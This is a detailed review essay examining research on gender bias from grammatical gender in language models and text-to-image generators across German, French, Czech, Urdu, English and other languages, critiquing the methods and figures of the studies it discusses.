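A more general problem is that some words are more probable than others in almost any context, and the researchers describe no correction for this. If LeoLM simply produces *Männer* more readily than *Frauen* after *einige*, the masculine will be more probable after every form, including the feminine, which is the pattern they observed. The same bias could also explain the threefold preference for "men" in English. One could estimate its size by replacing the first sentence with one that mentions no people and recording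 the probabilities again.

The scoring method may also have distorted the results. When a model split a word into pieces, the researchers counted only the probability of the first piece. If a model divided *Männer* into *Mä* and *nner*, the score for *Männer* would also include the probability of *Mädchen* ("girl"). The researchers chose this method because averaging over the pieces would have inflated the scores of split words, but multiplying the probabilities of the pieces would have avoided both problems.

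A smaller uncertainty is that all models except the two versions of GPT-2 ran in a compressed 4-bit format. The paper also gives the German word for "people" as *Personen* in most places but *Leute* in one example, and it reports both 10,560 and 9,240 German test items. The lower number would result from using seven forms instead of eight.

Most of these objections don't apply to comparisons between forms within German. Suppose a model gives *Männer* a probability of 4% and *Frauen* 1% after the masculine form, but 3% and 2% after the form with the gender star. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. The general popularity of *Männer* can't explain the change, because the word and the model are the same in both cases. The finding that inclusive forms raised the probabilities of *Frauen* and *Personen* comes from this kind of comparison, so it deserves considerably more weight than the contrast with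 English.

*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) runs the same models in several languages, which makes the languages easier to compare. Its story prompts specify a male or female gender, and it compares the adjectives in the two sets of stories. With Llama-3.1-8B, the sets differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. With Qwen-3-8B, the difference was about the same in both groups of languages. Because the prompts state the gender, these results don't show what the models assume when gender is left open. But if an apparent effect of grammar can appear in one model but not another, results from a single German model can't show how German affects models in general.

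### Nouns for objects

A model might assume that an *Arzt* is a man because writers so often use the word for men. Or masculine nouns might carry male associations whatever they refer to. Nouns for objects such as bridges offer a way to test the second explanation, because they have grammatical gender but don't refer to men or women.

In a well-known experiment reported in 2003, Boroditsky, Schmidt and Phillips asked German and Spanish speakers to describe objects in English. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German (*die Brücke*) and masculine in Spanish (*el puente*). German speakers described bridges with adjectives like "elegant", while Spanish speakers used ones like "strong". Mickan and colleagues failed to replicate the result in 2014. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), many researchers see no compelling evidence that grammatical gender affects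 how people think about objects.

In *What an Elegant Bridge* (2024), Mihaylov and Shtedritski tested whether a noun's grammatical gender affects the adjectives language models choose for it. They had models supply adjectives for nouns, then trained a classifier to guess each noun's gender from the adjectives alone. The adjectives carried some information about gender, though only a little in some languages. With nouns for people and animals removed, the classifier was right 71% of the time for Bulgarian, 64% for German and 55% for Spanish, compared with 50% by chance.

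*Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) found that the gender of object nouns correlates with their meaning. Nouns of the same gender may therefore attract similar adjectives because their meanings are similar. A classifier could then predict a noun's gender from its adjectives even if models do not associate bridges with women. Similar meanings could also explain the correlation between noun gender and adjectives that *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* reports for Wikipedia in five languages.

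### Gender inside the model

Researchers can also examine the vectors that a model computes for words in context. If masculine and feminine nouns differ consistently along a direction in this vector space, that direction at least partly represents grammatical gender. To interpret *Arzt*, researchers need to know whether the same direction also separates men from women.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, looked for a grammatical gender direction in French and Spanish. They put almost 6,000 object nouns per language into simple sentences. Their simplest method, subtracting the average vector of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine ones, was the most successful. They then removed this direction from the vectors of other words and measured how much of the gap between masculine and feminine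 remained.

On average, the gap between masculine and feminine object nouns shrank by 93%, while the gap between job titles such as *acteur* and *actrice* ("actor", "actress") shrank by only 18%. This suggests that the models represent the difference between actors and actresses largely separately from the gender of nouns like "table". However, the paper defines its scores inconsistently. One formula measures what is left along the direction that was just removed, which would be zero for every word. Another passage refers to a separate direction for male and female meaning, and the published numbers make sense only under something like that definition.

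Xiao and Li treated *acteur* as the masculine counterpart of *actrice* and did not separate sentences about a man from sentences about actors in general, so they did not test the generic masculine. They also used encoders such as CamemBERT, which represent text but do not normally generate it.

Other studies test whether a model uses the same gender directions in different languages. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) found that some directions are shared and others are specific to a language. A classifier trained to recognise gender from vectors in one language worked well in another. But when the researchers removed the gender directions found in one language, a classifier could still recognise gender in the other. Schröter and Basirat (2025), cited by Xiao and Li, found that grammatical gender transfers better between languages with similar gender categories,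 and that belonging to the same language family matters less.

A model may also process other languages through representations that resemble its English ones, since English makes up so much of its training text. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) offers some support. Classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences also had some success in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese without further training. The researchers suggest that English-dominant representations may explain this, but they did not study gender.

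None of these studies of internal representations tests the generic masculine. A test would need sentences in which people have labeled *Lehrer* as generic or male-specific, and Müller-Spitzer and colleagues have published suitable labels. Researchers could then check whether the vector for a generic *Lehrer* is closer to that of the male-specific *Lehrer* or to that of English "teacher". If it is closer to "teacher", the model's default reading of *einen Arzt* might depend less on the masculine form than on what the model has learned about doctors from English.

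## What models write when the request names no gender

Probability tests measure which word a model would write next, but users see whole answers, mostly to questions that have nothing to do with gender. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) counts how often such answers in French contain a generic masculine. The prompts included "Can goldfish survive in mint syrup?" and "What are the requirements to become a lifeguard?" Counts like these show which forms a model uses, but stories are better evidence of how it interprets them.

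### Everyday questions in French

Doyen and Todirascu first built a list of French nouns for people by expanding an existing list of 1,107 nouns to more than 16,000, using dictionaries and Wikidata. Some of these sources also contained words for animals and machines (a *distributeur* can be a distributor or a dispenser), so the researchers accepted nouns from them only if three separate classifiers agreed that the word normally refers to a person. Because a word like *facteur* can mean either "postman" or "factor" depending on context, they also had GPT-4o mini check whether each noun referred to a person in the answer where it appeared. On a sample of about 2,000 nouns, it mostly agreed with human annotators.

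The prompts came from four collections. French Wikipedia users wrote one, and volunteers wrote another as chat exchanges for the Open Assistant project. The other two consisted of translated or AI-generated text. The researchers removed prompts that seemed to concern a particular person, such as those with a name, the word *qui* ("who") or a phrase like "my teacher". They kept 10,000 prompts without a generic masculine, such as the goldfish prompt, and 4,556 with one, such as the prompt about becoming a lifeguard (*sauveteur*).

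Six models answered: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3. For each model, the researchers took the total number of nouns for people in its answers and divided three counts by it:

- generic masculines
- inclusive forms, such as *il ou elle* ("he or she") or *auteur·ice* ("author")
- neutral nouns, such as *personne*.

On average, the share of answers with at least one generic masculine was 28% for the first set of prompts and 79% for the second. The 28% is low mainly because most answers to questions like the one about goldfish don't mention any people. Among answers that did mention people, the share was between 69% and 76%, depending on the model.

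| Who answered | Generic masculines as a share of nouns for people | Answers with a generic masculine | Same, among answers that mention people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, prompts without a generic masculine | 54–59% | 27–30% | 69–76% |
| Six models, prompts with a generic masculine | 77–80% | 72–85% | 92–96% |
| People (Open Assistant) | 65% | 23% | 74% |
| People (French Wikipedia) | 61% | 31% | 73% |

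Inclusive forms were very rare, appearing in less than 1% of every model's answers to the first set of prompts and in about 2% at most for the second. Even these figures are high because they count *Mesdames et messieurs* ("Ladies and gentlemen") as inclusive. Llama used inclusive forms most often but sometimes got them wrong. It began a letter to a teacher with *Monsieur(e)*, although the feminine of *Monsieur* is *Madame*, and wrote *Mari(e)* for "husband or wife", although "wife" is *femme*. No model used the neutral pronoun *iel* except when explaining pronouns.

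### Models compared with people

The Open Assistant volunteers used a generic masculine in 23% of their answers, less often than any of the models, but they also mentioned people less often. People appeared in 31% of the volunteers' answers, 42% of the Wikipedia users' and between 35% and 41% of the models' (the table's third column divided by its fourth). Among answers that mentioned people, the models and both groups of writers were about equally likely to use a generic masculine. When nouns are counted instead of answers, the human writers used it slightly more than the models.

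This comparison can't establish whether the models are better than people, because the two mostly answered different questions. Only 677 of the 10,000 prompts came from the two collections that people had written. Doyen and Todirascu also suspect that the Wikipedia answers contain many generic masculines because those answers often summarise published articles. A fairer test would give the models the same questions that people had answered.

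The researchers compared the models on all three measures together, calling a model Pareto optimal if no other model did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Llama was Pareto optimal for both sets of prompts, and they describe it as the most gender-fair model. But a model can qualify by having the best score on a single measure. The Open Assistant answers had the highest share of generic masculines in the comparison, yet they also qualified because they had the highest share of neutral nouns.

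### Masculine prompts and masculine answers

Based on the rise from 28% to 79%, Doyen and Todirascu conclude that generic masculines in prompts lead to more of them in answers, and that users should know this. But much of the rise occurs simply because questions about people, such as lifeguards, usually get answers about people. By the same division as before, roughly 38% of answers to the first set mentioned people, compared with 83% for the second. That increase alone would have raised the share of answers with a generic masculine from 28% to about 61%.

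The rest of the rise comes from answers that mention people, where the share with a generic masculine rose from about 73% to 95%. Some of this is repetition, since it is hard to explain how to become a *sauveteur* without using the word. Neutral nouns fell from 15–18% of nouns for people to 5–9%, but the share of answers containing at least one rose for every model, again because more answers were about people. Asking each model the same question twice, once with the masculine noun and once with a neutral paraphrase, would have shown the effect of the wording more clearly.

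The researchers may also have filtered the two sets of answers unequally well. They meant to discard answers that referred to a specific man, for instance by name. In the first set they discarded between 28% and 66% of each model's answers, but in the second they discarded at most about 2%, and none of Claude's. The second set included the prompt "Explain the role of the President of the United States", so at least some answers probably named a president.

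### What the French figures measure

The most frequent nouns in Doyen and Todirascu's second set make it look even less reliable. *Homme* ("man") ranks second, with 3,589 uses, and *monsieur* ("sir" or "Mr") ninth, with 1,667. *Homme* can mean humanity in general, but *monsieur* refers to a man. Together they account for about 16% of the uses of the fifteen most frequent nouns. On the first set's list, *homme* accounts for about 5% and *monsieur* does not appear, so the 28% is probably closer to the truth than the 79%. Both lists also include *parent* and *humain* ("human"), which are masculine but probably do little to make readers think of men.

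The count of neutral nouns errs in the other direction, because it covers only *gens* ("people") and the singular and plural of *personne* and *individu*. *Le voisinage* ("the neighbourhood") was not counted when an answer used it instead of *les voisins*, although such paraphrases reduced the male lean in the French reading experiment. Doyen and Todirascu had themselves built a system that rewrites French masculines as collective nouns.

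A more basic limit is that the figures record grammatical forms, not whether a masculine noun refers specifically to a man. For the most frequent noun in the first set, *professionnel*, that question may have no answer. Advice to consult *un professionnel* doesn't refer to any particular person. The figures are still a useful estimate of how often users see a form that tends to make readers think of men.

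They are also getting old, since all six models date from 2024 or early 2025. *Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025) covers models of similar age (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini) but adds German and Russian. Masculine forms made up 60% of the total in its 4,050 workplace dialogues, and the masculine bias appeared in every model and language. These results come from models given no special instructions. In German work by Schmidt and Hess, which Doyen and Todirascu cite, a strict system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) led to many more neutral and mixed forms.

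### Stories in Czech and Slovenian

In *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts* (Derner and Batistič, 2025), models wrote stories from 100 prompts in each language. The prompts named a place but no people, as in "Write a short story that took place in a call center". Another model then listed every word that referred to a person and showed gender. The table gives the number of masculine words per feminine word for the five models that wrote in both languages.

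| Model | Czech | Slovenian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.77 | 1.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.11 | 2.22 |

The results differ more between models than between the two languages. Two of the models wrote about men and women almost equally often in both languages, so extensive grammatical gender does not necessarily make a model write mostly about men.

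These ratios count gendered words, not characters in the stories, so a long story about one man can outweigh several short ones about women. In one story, a woman called Petra takes a breath and picks up the phone, and a young man speaks at the other end. That passage has three feminine words (her name and two verbs) and three masculine ones (a verb, an adjective and the noun for "man"). Derner and Batistič also count generic masculines as male because readers tend to take them that way, so the ratios reflect both grammatical gender and how readers are likely to interpret it.

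Four of the five models used more masculine words in Czech than in Slovenian. The researchers suggest that Czech writers use the generic masculine more widely, or that the difference reflects gender equality in the two countries, but they tested neither explanation. Some of the gap could also come from the labelling, which was done by GPT-4.1 for Czech and GPT-4o for Slovenian. On hand-labelled sentences, the two models scored 0.83 and 0.79 respectively, where 1 means no missed or wrong words.

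### Protagonists in Urdu

Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write one Urdu story for each of 31 titles. The prompt asked for about 2,000 words in a Pakistani setting and did not mention the main character. A native speaker labelled the 93 stories and found 70 male protagonists and 19 female ones. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek each wrote 22 male and 7 female protagonists, and Qwen wrote 26 male and 5 female.

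The Urdu pronoun *woh* covers both "he" and "she", but nouns are masculine or feminine, and adjectives and many verbs agree with them, so a writer could hardly keep a protagonist's gender open for 2,000 words. If the titles leave the choice open, the count therefore comes close to showing which gender the models assume by default.

Some of the story titles in the prompts suggest a gender, although Adeeba and colleagues describe the prompts as gender-neutral. Four titles come from fables about animals, such as a thirsty crow and a greedy dog, whose Urdu names are masculine nouns. Two others name a blind man and a headless horseman, while "The Second Woman" and "Sultana's Dream" point to a woman. Even if all 18 stories with the six masculine titles had male protagonists, removing them would leave 52 men and at most 19 women, so these titles can't explain the lean toward men.

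The researchers repeated five of the titles twice to see whether the result was stable. They report 29 male and 7 female protagonists over three runs, but this total includes the original stories, which had 13 male and 1 female. The new stories alone had 16 male and 6 female protagonists, which is still a lean towards men but a weaker one.

The same models also wrote English stories for seven of the titles, with 15 female protagonists and 6 male ones. The researchers warn against attributing this reversal to Urdu grammar, because several of the seven titles belong to well-known stories about women or girls, such as "The Yellow Wallpaper" and "The Story of an Hour". They also compare the English stories with the whole Urdu collection, although using only the Urdu stories for the same seven titles would have removed most of the problem. Even then, the original stories may have influenced the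 English versions more, since the models retold known plots more faithfully in English than in Urdu.

The Urdu stories also show that a masculine form does not always refer to a male character. DeepSeek sometimes introduced a female protagonist and several sentences later gave her masculine verbs, such as *jāntā* instead of *jāntī* ("knows"). A count of grammatical forms would record a masculine there, though the character is a woman. In another story, DeepSeek called a girl and her companion *do nau-jawān*, which the researchers translate as "two young men" and list as an error. The phrase could equally be a generic masculine for a mixed pair.

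Urman, Domahidi and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Gender Representation in Large Language Models*, testing 24 open-weight models in English, German, Russian, Czech, Albanian and Serbian. They examined which genders the models associate with traits such as dominance and weakness, with nonbinary people among the possible answers. Traditional stereotypes persisted to varying degrees, and associations with nonbinary people differed substantially between languages. A model can make such stereotyped associations whether its protagonists are mostly men or mostly women, so these results provide little evidence about which gender it gives protagonists by default.

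### Talking animals in English

In *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), six models continued stories in which an animal speaks, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". The researchers used seven animals and four places, and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They collected 23,800 continuations of up to three sentences. Software identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 200 stories.

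The animal was "it" or had no pronoun in 57% of the stories, male in 41% and female in 2%. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier survey in which about 1,300 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, continued nearly the same sentence. The last column of the table leaves out the animals without a gender.

| Who continued the story | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
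|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

This preference for male characters arose without grammatical gender, so a similar preference in French or Urdu stories is not in itself evidence that grammar caused it. People also favored male characters, but less strongly. Gender also varied with the kind of animal. Over half of the female characters were cats, while only 8 of 3,400 bears were female.

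The survey used only the river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories, where 32% of the animals were male and 3% were female. The models wrote about male animals somewhat less often than people did, and about female animals far less often.

Four of the six models most often gave the animal no gender. This is also a default, and English makes it easy, since a writer can call a bear "it" and three sentences may not need a pronoun at all. Calling a doctor "it" would be insulting, so a story about a doctor would need "they" or a lot of repetition. The models used "they" for an animal only twice in the whole collection, while about 3% of the people did, according to the University of Washington (2026).

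Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers encourage neutral wording to avoid accusations of bias, and they argue that this erases female characters. They have no direct evidence about the training, and they had chosen animals partly because they expected developers not to have added safeguards for such stories. Ordinary English usage explains at least some of the neutrality, since nearly half of the people also avoided gender, and both people and models usually did so for birds.

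Models that avoided gender more often also did not lean more strongly male. OLMo avoided gender most often, and the animals it did gender were male about as often as the ones people gendered. Mistral avoided gender second most often, but only 9 of its 4,200 stories had a female animal. How often a model avoids gender seems to be separate from which gender it picks when it assigns one, and developers could change either without the other.

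The objection about visibility is stronger, because a child who reads a hundred of OLMo's stories will meet about three female animals, compared with thirteen in a hundred stories by people. Finkley and colleagues would rather have models spread genders more evenly across characters than avoid gender. The table can't show whether that is better, because the answer depends on what one wants from a default.

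### People with occupations

Models lean female for some kinds of character. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write free-form stories and found that female characters were overrepresented across occupations. *More of the Same* (2025) reports that models also produced more women than men, on average, when prompts for personas and biographies gave an occupation but no gender. Citing personal communication, the paper adds that developers of commercial models probably knew this already, which suggests that they may have intervened. Finkley and colleagues likewise think that developers have paid more attention to how models gender doctors and flight attendants than to how they gender rabbits.

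GPT-5.1's results show why a comparison of languages has to keep the characters the same. In Urdu, the model wrote 22 male protagonists and 7 female ones. In English, it wrote 5 female protagonists and 2 male ones, though from titles that favoured women. In its English animal stories, 97% of the gendered characters were male. The two English results differ from each other at least as much as the Urdu and English protagonists do.

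Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI models, generated more than 650,000 stories with 23 models in ten languages, including French, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. The prompts gave a short description of the protagonist, such as "a person from North Africa", and left the rest to the model. A collection this large would make it easier to compare how often models write male and female protagonists in each language when given the same description with no mention of gender. Researchers would first need to check the description's wording in each language, because the word for "person" is grammatically feminine in French (*une personne*) and masculine in Arabic (*shakhs*).

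## Who appears in generated images

In text, *der Arzt* can leave some doubt about whether the doctor is a man. An image leaves less doubt, because a request for a photo of *einen Arzt* usually produces a face, and most viewers will take the person for a man or a woman. Images therefore show more directly than grammatical forms in text which gender a model has assumed.

Most image generators have a text encoder, which converts the prompt into vectors, and an image network, which turns random noise into a picture that fits those vectors. Researchers can reuse the same noise and change only the wording. When Friedrich and colleagues did this with a model called MultiFusion, English "doctor" and German *Doktor* produced pictures that were nearly identical except for the person's apparent gender.

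The people in generated images don't exist, so only their apparent gender can be measured. The researchers used FairFace, a program that labels every face male or female. Its labels matched human labels for 93% of 250 generated images. FairFace has no third category, so its counts can't show whether any wording produces people who look nonbinary.

### Four wordings in nine languages

Friedrich and colleagues published their test, MAGBIG, at a computational linguistics conference in 2025. It covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, as in "an ambitious person". Five of its nine languages have masculine and feminine nouns for occupations (Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish). The others are English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The prompts ask for a photo of a face and name the occupation in up to four ways:

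- the masculine noun, as in *eines Buchhalters* ("of an accountant"), or the ordinary noun in languages without gendered nouns
- the feminine noun, *einer Buchhalterin*, in the five languages that have one
- a neutral paraphrase, "a person who manages finances for others as a profession"
- the gender star, *eine\*r Buchhalter\*in*, in German only.

Software translated the English prompts, and native speakers corrected about 10% of the results. For jobs such as "maid", the software tended to choose a feminine noun, so the researchers generated 100 alternative translations and took the most probable one with a masculine noun. This keeps the wordings comparable, but some of the masculine nouns are poor examples of the generic masculine. German speakers mostly know dental assistants as *Zahnarzthelferinnen*, so a prompt with the masculine *Zahnarzthelfer* could reasonably lead a model to show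 a man.

The researchers count 3,630 prompts, but the groups they list add up to 3,780. The difference equals the number of gender-star prompts. They generated 100 images per prompt with each of five models and report more than 1.8 million images. The true number is probably lower, because that total is correct only if every model received every prompt, and three of the models ran in fewer languages. It is still by far the largest such test described here.

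### Distance from an even split

MAGBIG's score is the mean absolute deviation, or MAD. For each prompt, the researchers take the share of faces that look female, subtract one half and ignore the sign. They then average over all prompts:

MAD = (1/|*X*|) × Σ |*P*(*x*) − 0.5|

Here *X* is the set of prompts and *P*(*x*) is the share for prompt *x*. A score of 0 means every prompt gave equal numbers of men and women. A score of 0.5 means each prompt gave only men or only women. The researchers chose an even split as the target, and they accept that others, such as employment figures, could suit other purposes.

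Chance alone produces a score above 0. If a coin flip decided the gender in each of 100 images, the average distance would be about 0.04. The researchers used a more cautious chance level of about 0.08, which assumes twice as much random variation, and the models still scored well above it.

The exceptions were languages that a model had not learned, for which its pictures were close to random. A low score can therefore mean either that a model is balanced or that it could not interpret the prompt.

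The score varied between languages, but the researchers conclude that bias has no clear link to how a language uses grammatical gender. Prompts in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese also gave strongly skewed results. MultiFusion scored much higher in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine nouns for occupations.

MAGBIG did not find a pattern that separates languages with gendered nouns from those without. Yet Alexander Fraser, one of the researchers, says in the Technical University of Munich's press release about the work, *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025), that "language structures have a considerable influence" on the images. The two statements are compatible if Fraser means the choice of words within a language. Feminine nouns produced almost only women in all the languages that have them, so the models clearly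 respond to gendered forms.

### The same score with more men

A score that measures only how far results are from an even split between men and women can miss a shift toward men. In an invented example, a model draws men for 60% of English prompts about a doctor and 10% of those about a nurse. In German, with masculine nouns, the figures are 100% and 50%. The average distance from an even split is 25 percentage points in both languages, although the German prompts produce men 40 points more often for each job.

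| Occupation | Men, English | Distance from 0.5 | Men, German masculine | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 60% | 0.10 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Nurse | 10% | 0.40 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Average | 35% | **0.25** | 75% | **0.25** |

The share of men rises by 40 points for both occupations, yet the MAD is 0.25 in both languages. The masculine noun moves doctors away from an even split and nurses towards it, and the two changes cancel. A language with a strong masculine effect can score better than English if the English prompts mostly produce women for enough of the occupations.

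A small German experiment had a similar result. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) requested images of groups of people in 50 technical and scientific occupations and 20 social and educational ones. They named each occupation in the German masculine (*Geologen*), in the German masculine and feminine together (*Geologen und Geologinnen*), and in English ("geologists"). The table shows the share of people depicted who were men.

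| Occupations and model | German masculine | German pair | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, DALL-E 3 | 72% | 63% | 72% |
| Technical, FLUX.1 | 83% | 53% | 74% |
| Social, DALL-E 3 | 52% | 54% | 40% |
| Social, FLUX.1 | 60% | 31% | 36% |

For social occupations, the share of men in FLUX.1's pictures was 24 percentage points higher with the German masculine than in English. It rose from 14 points below an even split to 10 points above, so a measure that ignores direction would rate the masculine as an improvement. The evidence is thin, because each model made one picture per prompt and the people in one picture are not independent of each other. Twenty pictures per wording are too few to establish the size of the effect, but they do show that such a measure can mislead on real data as well as in invented examples.

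*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested five other models with the MAGBIG prompts in English and German, plus added prompts for groups. Its main score, the MAD for gender, did not differ significantly between the languages. However, in two of the five models, the share of men was higher by roughly 10 points or more with the masculine noun in German than with the ordinary noun in English. Playground v2.5 had the highest share in English, at about 70%, while both Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium exceeded 80% in German.

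Other figures in the same work seem to show the opposite. Across all wordings, men made up 86% of the faces for construction and maintenance jobs in English and 70% in German. Klassert and colleagues interpret this as less bias in German, but the German figures appear to include prompts with feminine nouns, which explicitly ask for a woman, and English had no equivalent prompts.

They also made only four images per prompt, which raises the score expected by chance. With four images, coin flips would give an average distance of about 0.19, while their chance level implies about 0.08. DALL-E 3 scored 0.195. They report that no model reached the chance level, but if they calculated the score prompt by prompt, DALL-E 3 was about as balanced as coin flips would be.

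For two of the models tested in MAGBIG, MultiFusion and AltDiffusion, any average shift toward men caused by masculine nouns must have been fairly small. Friedrich and colleagues also averaged these models' deviations with their signs, and the result was nearly always around 0, which means that the two models drew men and women about equally often overall. The researchers left out the numbers as misleading, because an all-male and an all-female occupation would cancel out. That makes the signed average a poor measure of stereotyping, but it is more useful than the unsigned average for comparing languages.

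The same result suggests that the two models did not treat masculine nouns as strictly male. If they had, masculine prompts would have produced almost only men, just as feminine prompts produced almost only women. In most languages, men were the majority for more than half of the occupations, but that count does not measure how large the majorities were. Human readers similarly lean towards men after a masculine noun without ruling out women.

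### What a paraphrase changes

Replacing the noun with a neutral paraphrase lowered the MAGBIG score on average but never removed the bias. The score fell most in French and with AltDiffusion. With MultiFusion, the difference was not statistically reliable in English or Spanish.

Grammar could be part of the reason. The word for "person" is feminine in French, German, Italian and Spanish, so the new prompt replaces a masculine noun with a feminine one. But paraphrasing also matters in English, where neither wording has grammatical gender. For *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of generated pictures of people, researchers gave the image generator Midjourney 67 occupations in both wordings. Men appeared in 82% of the pictures when the prompt named the occupation and in 66% when it described the role. With one picture per prompt, the gap is 11 pictures, but it suggests that job titles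 evoke stereotypes more strongly than descriptions of the work do.

The word "person" may itself be biased towards men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) cites Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that CLIP applied the label "person" more readily to white and male faces than to others. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and some image generators use it as their text encoder. These generators could therefore still favour men when a prompt uses "person" instead of an occupation noun.

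Paraphrases also usually made the pictures fit the request less well, according to Friedrich and colleagues, who used CLIP to measure how closely each picture matched the prompt with the occupation noun. A prompt for a pilot gave a close-up of a face, while a description of the pilot's work tended to give a wider scene. With MultiFusion, generating 100 pictures with a visible face took a median of 122 attempts using paraphrases and 109 using occupation nouns. With the newer CogView4, the medians were 106 and 100.

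These drawbacks are modest, and whether they matter depends on what the image is for. Someone who needs a portrait for a staff directory would mind the wider scene more than someone illustrating an article about aviation. The match score may also overstate the loss in languages with gendered nouns, because the comparison text contains a masculine noun and a picture could lose points for showing a woman.

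### How the gender star becomes feminine

The gender star gave German a slightly lower MAD than either the masculine or the paraphrase. Images matched the prompt slightly less well than with the masculine but better than with the paraphrase. However, when everything else stayed the same, the star sometimes turned a man into a woman but did not usually turn a woman into a man. Women were in the majority for most occupations.

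The likely reason is how the text encoder splits the word into tokens, each of which has a number. Friedrich and colleagues give the example of the word for "lawyer":

| Form | Pieces | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| *Juristin* (feminine) | *Jurist* + *in* | 5, 71 |
| *Jurist\*in* (gender star) | *Jurist* + *\** + *in* | 5, 142, 71 |

*Jurist\*in* and *Juristin* share their first and last tokens. The encoder's training data contains many words for women that end in *-in*, but few examples with a star before that ending. If the star token has little effect, *Jurist\*in* is almost the same input as *Juristin*, and the model draws a woman. The star can therefore move the result further from an even split for an occupation that the model already draws as mostly female.

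This explanation fits the pictures, but the researchers did not test it by changing the tokens. They suggest giving *\*in* its own token and adding more such forms to the training data, which would also test the explanation. They saw similar results with the raised dot in French. German readers also tend to think of women when they see the star, so part of the effect may come from how writers use these forms, not only from how software splits them.

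### Nouns that contradict the stereotype

MAGBIG's nouns mostly come in pairs, such as *Buchhalter* and *Buchhalterin*. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) looked instead for nouns without a counterpart of the other gender. Their test, GRAMVIS, has 40 nouns each from French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish, 200 in all, whose grammatical gender differs from the gender people stereotypically associate with the word. For example, the French *une sentinelle* ("a sentry") is feminine but suggests a man, while the German *der Wildfang* is masculine but can mean "tomboy". At least three of five annotators had to agree that the stereotype and the grammar differed.

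The researchers put each noun into four prompt templates and translated it into English and Chinese for comparison. Three models, DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro, made four pictures per prompt, 28,800 in total. Three other AI models classified the people as male, female or neither, and at least two had to agree.

In the headline results, masculine nouns gave 73% men, compared with 22% for their English translations. Feminine nouns gave 38% women, compared with 28% in English. The 28% does not match the detailed results, which average 35%. That would make the difference only 3 points, which Saeed and colleagues also report elsewhere in the paper. The next table gives the share of men, averaged over the published results for each model and language.

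| Nouns | English translation | Chinese translation | Original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 masculine nouns with a female stereotype | 23% men | 32% men | 74% men |
| 111 feminine nouns with a male stereotype | 65% men | 80% men | 62% men |

Compared with English, the masculine nouns had a large effect, but the feminine nouns had almost none. Compared with Chinese, the feminine nouns raised the share of women by 18 percentage points. The researchers suspect that developers have done more to reduce bias in English, especially for occupations and positions of power, but they acknowledge that they can't prove this with their data.

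The three models also differed. Flux drew more women after feminine nouns (36%) than after the English translations (22%), as expected. DALL-E 3 drew fewer women after feminine nouns (35%) than after the English translations (49%).

### How much of the GRAMVIS effect is grammar

Many of the GRAMVIS nouns don't normally refer to people. The Spanish list includes the words for perfume, ballet and crying, and the Italian list includes embroidery. These nouns appear in prompts for an image of one individual who embodies, for example, the essence of a perfume. They may test whether masculine grammar alone makes a model draw a man, but they reveal little about how the model interprets the word for doctor.

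Some translations are also loose. French *un canon* means "a cannon" and only informally an attractive person. German *Backfisch*, a dated word for a teenage girl, also means "fried fish". A model could easily miss the intended meaning of either word. The English meanings the researchers list include "teenage girl" and "female demon seducing men". If the English prompts used these words, the share of men in the English images is low partly because some prompts asked for a woman.

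The word list also has grammatical errors. It gives *un sage-femme* for "midwife", although the noun is normally feminine and *un* suggests a male midwife. *Grisette* and *starlette* also appear as masculine but are feminine in French. The list includes Spanish *la boxeadora*, which means a female boxer and has a masculine counterpart, *boxeador*, so it should not have met the researchers' criteria.

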